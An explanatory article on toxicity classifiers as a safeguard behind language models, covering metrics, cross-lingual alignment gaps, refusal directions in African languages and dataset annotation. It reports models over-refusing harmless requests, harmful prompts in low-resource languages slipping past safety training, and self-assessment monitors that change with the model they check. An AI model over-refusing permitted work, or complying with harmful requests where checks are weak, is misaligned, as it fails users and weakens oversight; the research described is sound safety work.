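# Toxicity classifiers as a safeguard behind language-model alignment: annotation, translation and transfer across languages

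## What a toxicity classifier is and where it sits behind a language model

A toxicity classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning model that scores or labels text for toxicity, meaning rude, abusive, threatening or hateful language. Websites ran such classifiers on readers' comments before chatbots were common. Developers of large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now run them on users' prompts and the models' replies. Developers usually also train the language model itself to avoid abusive output, and the classifier is a safeguard for when that training fails.

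Those cases are more frequent in some languages than in others, and classifiers also work less well in some languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes toxicity detection as less mature outside English, especially for dialects, mixed-language text and languages with little data. Much of the research on multilingual classifiers therefore aims to make them work in languages with few labelled examples.

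The smaller classifiers are mostly encoders, models that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) for classification and do not generate text. The larger ones are guard models, usually fine-tuned language models that check a chatbot's prompts or replies against a list of harms. Because both kinds reduce a text to something a program can act on, *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, calls classification a bridge between generating text and moderating it. The same classifiers also sift user comments for moderators, filter toxic pages out of training data, and grade model outputs in safety experiments.

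### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a rude rhyme about a colleague's accent. The prompt may first go through an input check, where a classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1, say 0.62. The system treats a text as toxic if its score is above a set threshold, so it would pass this prompt to the language model if the threshold were 0.8 but intervene if it were 0.5.

A system can intervene without refusing to answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's words, when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. The company stops the model from answering at all only in "a narrow set of cases". A system can also switch models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an arrangement in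 which the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers queries on some topics.

The input check is optional, and it can flag legitimate requests. If someone pastes in an abusive message from a former partner and asks how to respond, a classifier that scores only the wording will flag the request.

If the prompt passes the input check, the language model replies. It may decline, offer a friendly rhyme instead, or write what the user asked for. An output check then scores the reply, often together with the prompt, because a reply such as "Yes, all of them" could be harmless or hateful depending on the question. The output check also covers failures that inspecting the prompt would not reveal, since pretrained models can produce toxic text even from benign or ambiguous prompts, as Dan and colleagues note.

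The system releases a reply that scores below the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system can block the reply and show a stock refusal, or have the same model or a specialised editing model rewrite the reply and then check the new version. It can also queue the exchange for human review. Human review is too slow for most live conversations, so it tends to serve other purposes, such as finding errors in the classifier or deciding what to do about an account. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review, and its measures against accounts range from warnings to termination.

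Several classifiers may run at once, each for one type of harm. According to Anthropic, its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) while limiting both the computation they use and the number of interventions on harmless content. These constraints favour small models, or arrangements in which a classifier that uses little computation passes only doubtful cases to one that uses more.

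### Why the classifier is separate

Alignment training teaches a language model to follow intended behaviour, including declining harmful requests. In one common form, the model first learns to imitate examples of good replies. Annotators then compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the annotators consistently prefer civil replies, the language model becomes more civil. This change is spread across the same parameters that hold the model's grammar, knowledge and other abilities.

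That makes it hard to adjust one part of a model's alignment on its own. Developers who want a model to recognise a new insult can train it further, but the training may also change other behaviour. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning a model to learn a low-resource language made it less likely to refuse, even though the data contained no harmful material. With a separate classifier, developers can add labelled examples of the insult and retrain the classifier without changing the language model.

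A classifier is also easier to test than a language model. Its output is a score or a label, so developers can run it on a few thousand texts that people have already labelled and count the errors. To test whether a language model avoids toxic replies, they have to generate replies, which vary from one attempt to the next, and then have a person or an automated system, often a toxicity classifier, judge each one.

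Tuning can be as simple as moving the threshold. Recent releases show that safeguards can be changed separately from the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5, which it offers to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

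Anthropic's misuse classifiers are examples of classifiers used as a safeguard behind a language model, but they target dangerous help rather than toxicity, so they are not evidence of how well anyone detects insults. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) illustrates this kind of help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. When Anthropic announced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it described classifiers trained on synthetic prompts and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

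Classifiers vary in how separate they are from the model they monitor. A guard model fine-tuned from the chatbot it monitors may well share some of the chatbot's weaknesses, and if both learned mostly from English, they may fail on the same Amharic sentence. In the extreme case, the chatbot checks itself. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation right after replying. A short added instruction prompts the model to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute because the system has already processed the conversation, and the assessments improve as the model does. But any change to the model also changes the check, a dependence that a separate classifier avoids.

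### Toxic, offensive, hateful, unsafe

Researchers use several words for harmful text, and use them inconsistently. In their survey of harmful content, Zhang and colleagues treat the categories as overlapping, so one message can belong to more than one.

Toxicity is the broadest term for abusive language. The survey summarises a 2017 definition from Jigsaw, a Google unit, as covering disrespectful remarks that drive people away from a conversation. "Only an idiot would park like that" is a mild example. A list of banned words will miss implicit toxicity, which relies on sarcasm, euphemism or shared knowledge rather than rude words, as in "How nice that you've joined the grown-ups".

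Offensive language usually refers to vulgar or insulting wording, but definitions differ on whether it must target someone. "This damn printer has jammed again" would count under the 2019 definition by Zampieri and colleagues, which includes profanity even when it targets no one, but not under the 2018 definition by Wiegand and colleagues, which covers remarks that one person directs at another. A classifier trained on data labelled under the first definition will flag many harmless complaints.

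Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks people for a characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or gender. "People of that faith have no business living on our street" is hate speech, while "my neighbour has no business living on our street" is merely unfriendly. Platforms differ in the characteristics they list. In Zhang and colleagues' summaries, Meta's policy lists caste and X's lists age.

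Guard models detect unsafe content, a broader category that includes requests for dangerous or illegal help as well as abuse. "How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing?" is polite and not toxic, but a guard model may be right to flag it. Conversely, a crude joke between friends can be toxic without fitting any of a guard model's categories. A good score for detecting unsafe content is therefore weak evidence that a model detects toxicity, and the two need separate tests. Annotators also often disagree about what counts as toxic.

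### Counting right and wrong decisions

One small example is enough to calculate all the usual measures of a classifier. In this example, a classifier has scored ten texts, people have labelled four of them toxic, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Text | Score | Human label | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | toxic | flag | right |
| B | 0.90 | toxic | flag | right |
| C | 0.81 | harmless | flag | wrong (false positive) |
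| D | 0.72 | toxic | flag | right |
| E | 0.58 | harmless | flag | wrong (false positive) |
| F | 0.41 | harmless | pass | right |
| G | 0.33 | toxic | pass | wrong (false negative) |
| H | 0.20 | harmless | pass | right |
| I | 0.12 | harmless | pass | right |
| J | 0.04 | harmless | pass | right |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Three of the five flagged texts are toxic, so precision is 60%. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flagged, here 3/4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flagged, here 2/6, or 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove both false positives, but the classifier would also miss text D, and recall would fall to 50%.

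F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table, this gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values, so a classifier with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

All four numbers depend on the threshold, but two other measures use only the order of the scores. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. The four toxic and six harmless texts make 24 pairs of one toxic and one harmless text. Texts A and B each outscore all six harmless texts, D outscores five and G outscores three, so the toxic text scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

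Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more of the toxic texts. It is the mean of the precision values at each toxic text, going down the list: 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B, 3/4 at D and 4/7 at G. This mean is also 0.83.

The measures no longer agree when toxic text is rare. If the table had ten copies of every harmless text, 4 of its 64 texts would be toxic. Recall, the false positive rate and AUC would stay the same. Precision at the 0.5 threshold would drop from 60% to 13%, because there would be 20 false positives and still only 3 correct flags, and average precision would drop from 0.83 to 0.59. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the least useful figure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 94% of the time.

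Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic report that self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 99, so fewer than half the flagged conversations would be harmful. The researchers counted a conversation as harmful if a stronger classifier had flagged it, so the 78% does not reflect errors that both systems make.

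### High- and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a large amount of digital text and labelled data. English is the extreme case, and Spanish and Chinese also qualify for most purposes. A low-resource language has little of one or the other. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource, as Amharic is with its tens of millions.

A toxicity classifier needs enough ordinary text to learn a language well, and labelled examples to give it direct evidence of what the language's speakers find abusive. Many languages have the text but lack the labels. Jigsaw's 2020 multilingual toxicity task, as Dan and colleagues describe it, tested classifiers on Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian, but the labelled training data were in English, so even French had no labels for training.

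Resources also vary between forms of the same language. Hindi and English both have a great deal of written text, but many people combine the two in one message, often with the Hindi in Latin letters. Dan and colleagues find that both training and test data for this code-mixing are sparse. A detector that handles newspaper Hindi and newspaper English may still miss an insult that mixes the two.

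## Where alignment training falls short across languages, and what a second check adds

The shortage of labelled examples affects alignment training as well as classifiers. Dan and colleagues note that preference data, the comparisons between replies, remain concentrated in a few high-resource languages. The example replies that models learn to imitate are also mostly English. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) puts the non-English share of these replies in Llama 3's training data at only 3%.

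A Czech or Hausa speaker therefore depends largely on what the model learned from English. That can work, because multilingual models often represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. If a Spanish insult produces nearly the same internal vectors as its English translation, training the model to avoid the English insult will also affect its use of the Spanish one. The training carries over less when the vectors differ more.

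### What carries over from English

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, most of them taken directly from web pages. The researchers had 62 models continue a sample of the prompts, without any added safety filter, and scored the continuations' toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 0.197 in high-resource languages, 0.207 in medium-resource ones and 0.216 in low-resource ones. The multilingual models they compared were all highly toxic in Hindi and Czech, and least toxic in Russian and Dutch.

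These gaps are small compared with the differences between models, whose averages ran from 0.078 for a Llama 2 chat model to 0.328 for a Pythia model with no alignment training. The languages called "low-resource" were not those with the least data, which Perspective API does not cover. And if Perspective API's accuracy varies by language, some of the measured gap may come from the classifier.

English training alone can reduce toxicity in all these languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. They then generated 25 short continuations for each test prompt in 17 languages and measured the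 share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, this share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It fell proportionally less for larger models, from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B, probably because the researchers updated under 2% of those models' parameters.

They also found that the transfer likely happens because some of the neurons that promote toxic words do so in several languages at once. In mGPT, 36 of 196,608 neurons promoted toxic words, and the English training made them less active in every language. Turning these neurons down by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

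The benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's training data. To measure how closely each language's representations matched English, Li and colleagues tested how often they could find a sentence's English translation by comparing vectors. Toxicity fell more in languages that did better on this test (correlation 0.73). The training also made the models' text less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied.

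Continuing a text without becoming abusive is a different task from declining a harmful request. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that training in English transferred poorly to declining harmful requests in other languages, and their own experiment included no low-resource languages.

### Refusal in low-resource languages

A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average internal vector for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones. Changing the model's activity along this direction changes how readily it refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests the direction from one language on others. As the title indicates, it carries over, but the paper covers only "safety-aligned" languages. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a language meets this criterion if the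 model refuses most harmful prompts in it and rarely complies, so the finding applies to languages in which refusal already works.

The picture is different for four African languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, built a dataset called LoDNA by translating harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question with local wording and references. For each language, the researchers calculated the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much of the English refusal direction it retained:

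retained share = (e · t) / (e · e) × 100%

Here e is the English direction, t is the direction in the other language, and the dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A result of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language push the model as far towards refusal as English ones do. For Swahili in Llama, the dot products were 4.73 and 17.32, so the retained share was 27%. For Hausa in the same model, the share was about −2%, so harmful prompts pushed the model very slightly away from refusal.

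In the main results, the translated questions retained less than 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, and six of the other 11 values were negative. Local wording cannot explain most of this loss, because the literal and localised questions produced nearly identical directions.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to begin a standard refusal, which averaged only about 1%. The remaining 99% were not all harmful replies, because the models often repeated the question, switched language or produced garbled text, and the measure would not count a refusal in unusual words. All the models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and their developers had not specifically aligned them for African languages. The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers did not alter the internal vectors to see whether refusals returned. Still,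 Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so poor command of the language cannot be the whole explanation.

### Extending alignment to more languages

Developers can also align a model directly in the target language. Lim and colleagues did this for Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, using a version of Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages. Fine-tuning on example replies cut the rate of toxic replies to unsafe Singlish prompts from 50.5% to 9.8%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated English statements about minority groups, the rate fell from 19.5% to 9.8%. Adding preference training lowered the two rates further, to 8.7% and 5.9%.

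Including harmless examples in the training data helped keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. The most successful combination used a preference method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, so the researchers could include ordinary prompts with helpful answers. That model refused 1.0% of harmless prompts, while a model trained only with DPO, on pairs of replies to unsafe prompts, refused 69.4%.

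The Singlish results probably understate the improvement. The best model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, yet the toxicity classifier marked 8.7% of its replies as toxic, so the classifier must have flagged many refusals. If the refusal count is right, at most 0.4% of the prompts received a toxic reply that was not a refusal. But Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, so this success is weak evidence about Amharic or Twi.

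In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) extended alignment to many more languages by generating training data from templates. They turned English prompts into templates with gaps, translated these, and filled the gaps with harmful or harmless details, some specific to the local culture. A model trained on this data learns to refuse the harmful version of a request and answer a harmless one with almost the same wording. The training set covers 44 languages and a separate test set covers 60.

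Their tests of existing models show that translated prompts drew more unsafe answers than the English originals from some models and fewer from others. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English prompts but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B did so for 13.0% of the English prompts and 5.3% of the translated ones. GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% in both cases, but it refused 31.8% of the matching harmless requests.

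The researchers then trained four smaller models, first on example replies and then with DPO. The table gives multilingual results before and after training. The last column measures toxicity on PolygloToxicityPrompts, where lower is better.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 4.7 → 5.8 |
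| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 7.8 → 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 7.0 → 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.4 → 6.1 |

Unsafe answers became rarer in all four models, by about as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included. But toxicity rose in two of the four, so teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not reliably make its language less abusive.

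Olmo also began refusing far more harmless requests. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Other abilities also declined, with Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems dropping from 84.0 to 68.5. Neuwinger and colleagues relied mainly on another language model to judge the answers, although judges from a second model family gave results in the same direction on a sample.

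### Replies and detection in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to harmful prompts and how well guard models detect them. Its dataset covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. A language model wrote English scenarios set in the relevant countries, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected and labelled them. Hate and harassment form one of ten categories, and the others include fraud, privacy violations and violence, so the results are about unsafe content in general rather than toxicity alone.

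To assess replies, Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how well ten models handled safe and unsafe prompts. These are five of the models, with scores out of 100:

| Model | African languages | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

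The gap is small for the best commercial model and very large for some small open ones. The judge belongs to the same model family as the top scorer, which might have raised that model's score. However, human reviewers who checked samples in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels.

A model can get a low score without giving harmful help. Many replies were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language, which the researchers call "incidental non-assistance". Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 for linguistic quality in African languages, against 74.1 in English. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would therefore make such a model look safer than it is. This accidental protection may also disappear as models get better at these languages, unless their safety training improves too.

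The guard models had a simpler task, labelling each prompt safe or unsafe. The researchers measured weighted F1, which averages the F1 for safe and unsafe prompts according to how common each is. Because about half the prompts were unsafe, random guessing would score around 50%. Nearly half the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss unsafe prompts, while most of the others tended to flag safe ones.

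General-purpose models often did better at this than the specialised guards. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6%. Most commercial models also did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English. Naming the type of harm was much harder, and no model reached 60% on the ten categories.

Training on the new data helped models both detect unsafe prompts and respond safely. A fine-tuned encoder with only 270 million parameters was competitive with models up to 30 times larger at detecting unsafe prompts. The test scenarios were new to it, but they came from the same process as its training data, which probably gave it an advantage over the other guard models. Fine-tuning AfriqueQwen3.5 4B on prompts and suitable replies raised its score for handling African-language prompts safely from 50.5 to 73.9, but lowered its score for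 cultural understanding from 58.2 to 47.8. When the researchers trained it to state a safety label and category before each reply, its safety score dropped to 38.5.

### What gets through two layers

How much a classifier adds depends on how many of the model's failures it catches. The share of harmful prompts that get past both is:

model's failure rate × classifier's miss rate on those failures

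The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Well-supported language | Poorly supported language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts on which the model fails | 2% | 20% |
| Share of those failures the classifier misses | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful prompts that get past both | 0.2% | 10% |

The classifier stops nine in ten of the model's failures in the well-supported language, but only half in the other. It still makes speakers of the second language safer, but it widens the relative gap between the languages. The model alone fails ten times as often in the second language as in the first, while the model and classifier together fail fifty times as often.

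This calculation needs the classifier's miss rate on the prompts where the model fails. An ordinary benchmark gives its miss rate on all harmful texts, which can be very different. Suppose the model fails on 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts in the poorly supported language, and the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000, so its recall is 90%. If its misses are spread evenly, 20 of them fall among the model's 200 failures and 2% of the prompts get through. If all 100 fall among those failures, 10% get through, as in the table, even though the classifier's recall is still 90%.

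The model and the classifier are likely to fail on the same prompts when they share weaknesses, which may happen if both learned mostly from English. If the classifier missed all of the model's failures, it would add no protection, and 20% of harmful prompts would still get through. Training the classifier on examples from speakers of the language could reduce this overlap.

AfriGuard does not show how much the failures overlap. Its guard models classified prompts, while the judge scored other models' replies, and the averages do not show whether the guard models and the replying models failed on the same prompts. It does suggest that a model can identify harmful prompts but still respond to them badly. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was good at labelling African-language prompts as safe or unsafe, yet scored only 55.1 for its own handling of them. Poor writing may explain part of that difference, but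 a separate check could still help, even if it uses a similar model.

The check can also block harmless requests that the model would have answered. If a model refused 3% of harmless prompts and a classifier flagged 5%, between 5% and 8% of harmless prompts would go unanswered, depending on how many both rejected.

A direct test would need speakers of a particular language to decide which of a particular model's replies in that language are harmful, and would then count how many of those the classifier flags.

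## How text is labelled as toxic

A toxicity classifier is trained on texts that people have labelled, and researchers usually test it on texts labelled in the same way. To build a labelled dataset, researchers choose texts, write guidelines, recruit and train annotators who speak the language, collect several labels for each text, and merge those labels into one. Choices at any of these stages can change what the classifier classes as toxic.

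### Choosing the texts

A random sample of posts resembles the traffic it came from but contains little abuse. Only 0.7% of the random tweets that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled for *HATEDAY* were hateful. At that rate, researchers would have to label about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

Searching for slurs and swear words is much cheaper than labelling a random sample, but it skews the dataset. Suppose a site has 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and the search returns 30 toxic comments and 70 harmless ones. The results are 30% toxic, compared with 1% for the whole site, but they leave out the other 70 toxic comments, which may be sarcastic or express contempt in ordinary words. A classifier trained on these results gets no examples of that kind of abuse, and a test set collected with the same word list will not reveal the weakness. The list also affects which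 groups the dataset covers. If it includes slurs about religion but none about caste, the dataset will contain little caste abuse.

In *RTP-LX*, De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) ran a multilingual list of toxic words and phrases over toxic prompts in 28 languages. The list matched only 24% of the prompts on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. It would probably match a larger share of everyday abuse, because the researchers deliberately included many prompts that were not openly toxic.

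An existing classifier can also select the texts. This can find abuse that contains no listed word, but whatever the classifier misses stays out of the dataset. Most of the RTP-LX prompts began this way, as English sentences from Reddit that Perspective API had scored.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the conversation to show annotators. "Go home" is kind when said to a colleague with a fever but hostile when said to an immigrant, so annotators who see only those two words have to guess. Yet most research has analysed comments without the surrounding conversation, according to *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*.

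### Writing the guidelines

Guidelines tell annotators what counts as toxic, and small differences in wording can change the labels. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that the labelling scheme accepted either condition alone. The two rules give different labels to the first two comments below.

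| Comment | Rude? | Likely to make people leave? | Public definition | Labelling scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ref's a clown", on a football forum | yes | no | harmless | toxic |
| A polite but graphic account of a toe operation, in a recipe discussion | no | yes | harmless | toxic |
| "Nobody wants you here, idiot, log off" | yes | yes | toxic | toxic |

Every comment that meets the public definition is also toxic under the labelling scheme, and so are some comments that don't meet it. If a classifier trained on those labels flagged the football comment, the flag would be correct according to its test data, but a moderator who had read only the public definition would call it a false positive.

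The second condition is also hard to apply. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* gives another version of the definition, in which the comment "may make you leave a discussion". Under that version, annotators judge their own reaction instead of predicting how people in general will react, and "may" is a lower bar than the other version's "likely". Toxic comments also do not always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

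Jigsaw is closing Perspective API at the end of 2026, but its labels will remain in use. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

### Following a rulebook or recording opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a rulebook whatever they think themselves, from descriptive annotation, in which they record their own views. A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce its policy, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

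To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. The last column below shows Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much annotators agreed beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

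| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given a short definition were no more consistent than those asked for their opinions. The same posts also tended to divide both groups, which suggests that annotators given the definition were falling back on their own views. One-sentence definitions like Jigsaw's may therefore do little to standardise labels, although the experiment covered only English posts from a single dataset.

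Many datasets were not clearly designed to be either descriptive or prescriptive. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets should ideally be prescriptive, because researchers built them to train classifiers that give a definite label. Data labelled in a way that doesn't match its purpose can be unusable. In an example from *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), a company wants to detect only explicit attacks on sexual minorities. Descriptive labels would not suit it, because they would also mark implied hate.

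Prescriptive guidelines take a lot of work, and they never cover every case. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. *Hate Speech Criteria* notes that even in criminal law, experts can disagree about whether a message is hate speech. Someone also has to decide whose view the guidelines adopt, but that decision is visible, so people who disagree with a rule can challenge it.

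### Recruiting and training annotators

Annotators need to know the language as people currently use it, including slang, insults and political references. Röttger and colleagues describe a shift from untrained online workers to people with relevant experience, partly because long guidelines take time to learn.

Annotator training usually includes a trial round. Tonneau and colleagues, for instance, had annotators label batches of 100 posts until they reached a set level of agreement. A trial can reveal unclear rules as well as careless annotators, so researchers may revise the guidelines before the main labelling begins.

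Large online projects also use test questions with known answers. Rob (2017), on the blog *Jungle Light Speed*, describes a set of comments rated by ten people each, where three to five is more usual. Test questions made up 10% of the task, and raters could continue only if they answered them accurately. This removes people who click at random, but can also remove careful readers who disagree with the official answers, which would be a mistake in a descriptive project.

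Researchers often cannot check who labelled the data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that Jigsaw released individual labels from almost 9,000 raters for one of its datasets. Most comments had three to ten raters. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw did not document the annotators' demographics or the labelling procedure for Perspective API itself. They draw partly on *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of how Perspective API was built and run.

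### Measuring agreement

The share of texts on which annotators agree can be misleading when toxic text is rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments. They agree that 2 are toxic and 92 are harmless, and they disagree about the other 6. Their raw agreement is 94%, so the observed disagreement is 0.06.

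To find the expected disagreement, put all 200 labels together. The 2 comments that both called toxic contribute 4 toxic labels and the disputed ones contribute 6, which makes 10 toxic labels and 190 harmless ones. The chance that two labels drawn at random differ is:

2 × (10/200) × (190/199) = 0.0955

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.0955, or about 0.37. It is low because the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 8 comments that at least one of them called toxic. If they had instead agreed on 47 toxic and 47 harmless comments and still disagreed on 6, raw agreement would still be 94% but alpha would be 0.88.

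In prescriptive annotation, a low alpha is a sign that the guidelines are unclear or that annotators are not applying them. In descriptive annotation, alpha may be low because annotators hold different views, and the statistic cannot separate those differences from mistakes. A high alpha does not show that the labels are right, because annotators who share a prejudice will agree with each other.

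### Merging the labels

A majority vote is the usual way to combine annotators' judgements into a single label. It is simple, but a comment that three of five annotators called toxic gets the same label as one that all five did. The people a comment is about can also be outvoted. If one of ten annotators belongs to the targeted group and is the only one to recognise a coded insult, the comment will be labelled "harmless".

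Labels can instead record how much raters disagree. In the Civil Comments dataset, which Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* makes searchable, each comment's label is the fraction of raters who considered it toxic, so a comment that seven of ten raters called toxic gets 0.7. This fraction measures agreement, not severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises could score higher than a vicious one that few people understand. With only three raters, the fraction is also coarse because it can take just four values.

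Researchers can also give some annotators' votes more weight. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) uses trustworthiness scores for annotators and publishes a confidence score with each label. Suppose one annotator with a weight of 0.9 labels a comment toxic, and two with weights of 0.4 each label it harmless. The weighted vote is 0.9 to 0.8, so the final label is toxic, although a simple majority vote would make it harmless. Weighting helps if the weights reflect care and skill, but not if they reflect how often an annotator agrees with the majority.

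If a dataset includes every individual label, developers can train a model to predict each annotator's answer and decide later how to combine the predictions. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which such models were better even at predicting the single merged label. They also describe "jury learning", which predicts how a group of annotators with chosen characteristics would judge a text. A chatbot's operator still has to decide whose predicted judgement counts when choosing whether to block a reply. Estimating a community's views reliably may also require dozens or hundreds of annotators for each text, far more than most datasets have.

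### Annotators' beliefs, dialects and reclaimed slurs

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found racial bias in hate speech annotation and showed that detectors wrongly flag text in African-American English, a group of varieties of English that many Black Americans speak, as toxic. Outsiders sometimes mistake its ordinary words and grammar for rudeness. Combining labels from more annotators does not correct this error if most of them make it.

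*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. The researchers asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and to answer questions about their own attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swear words, and five were harmless and written in African-American English, such as one that began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off".

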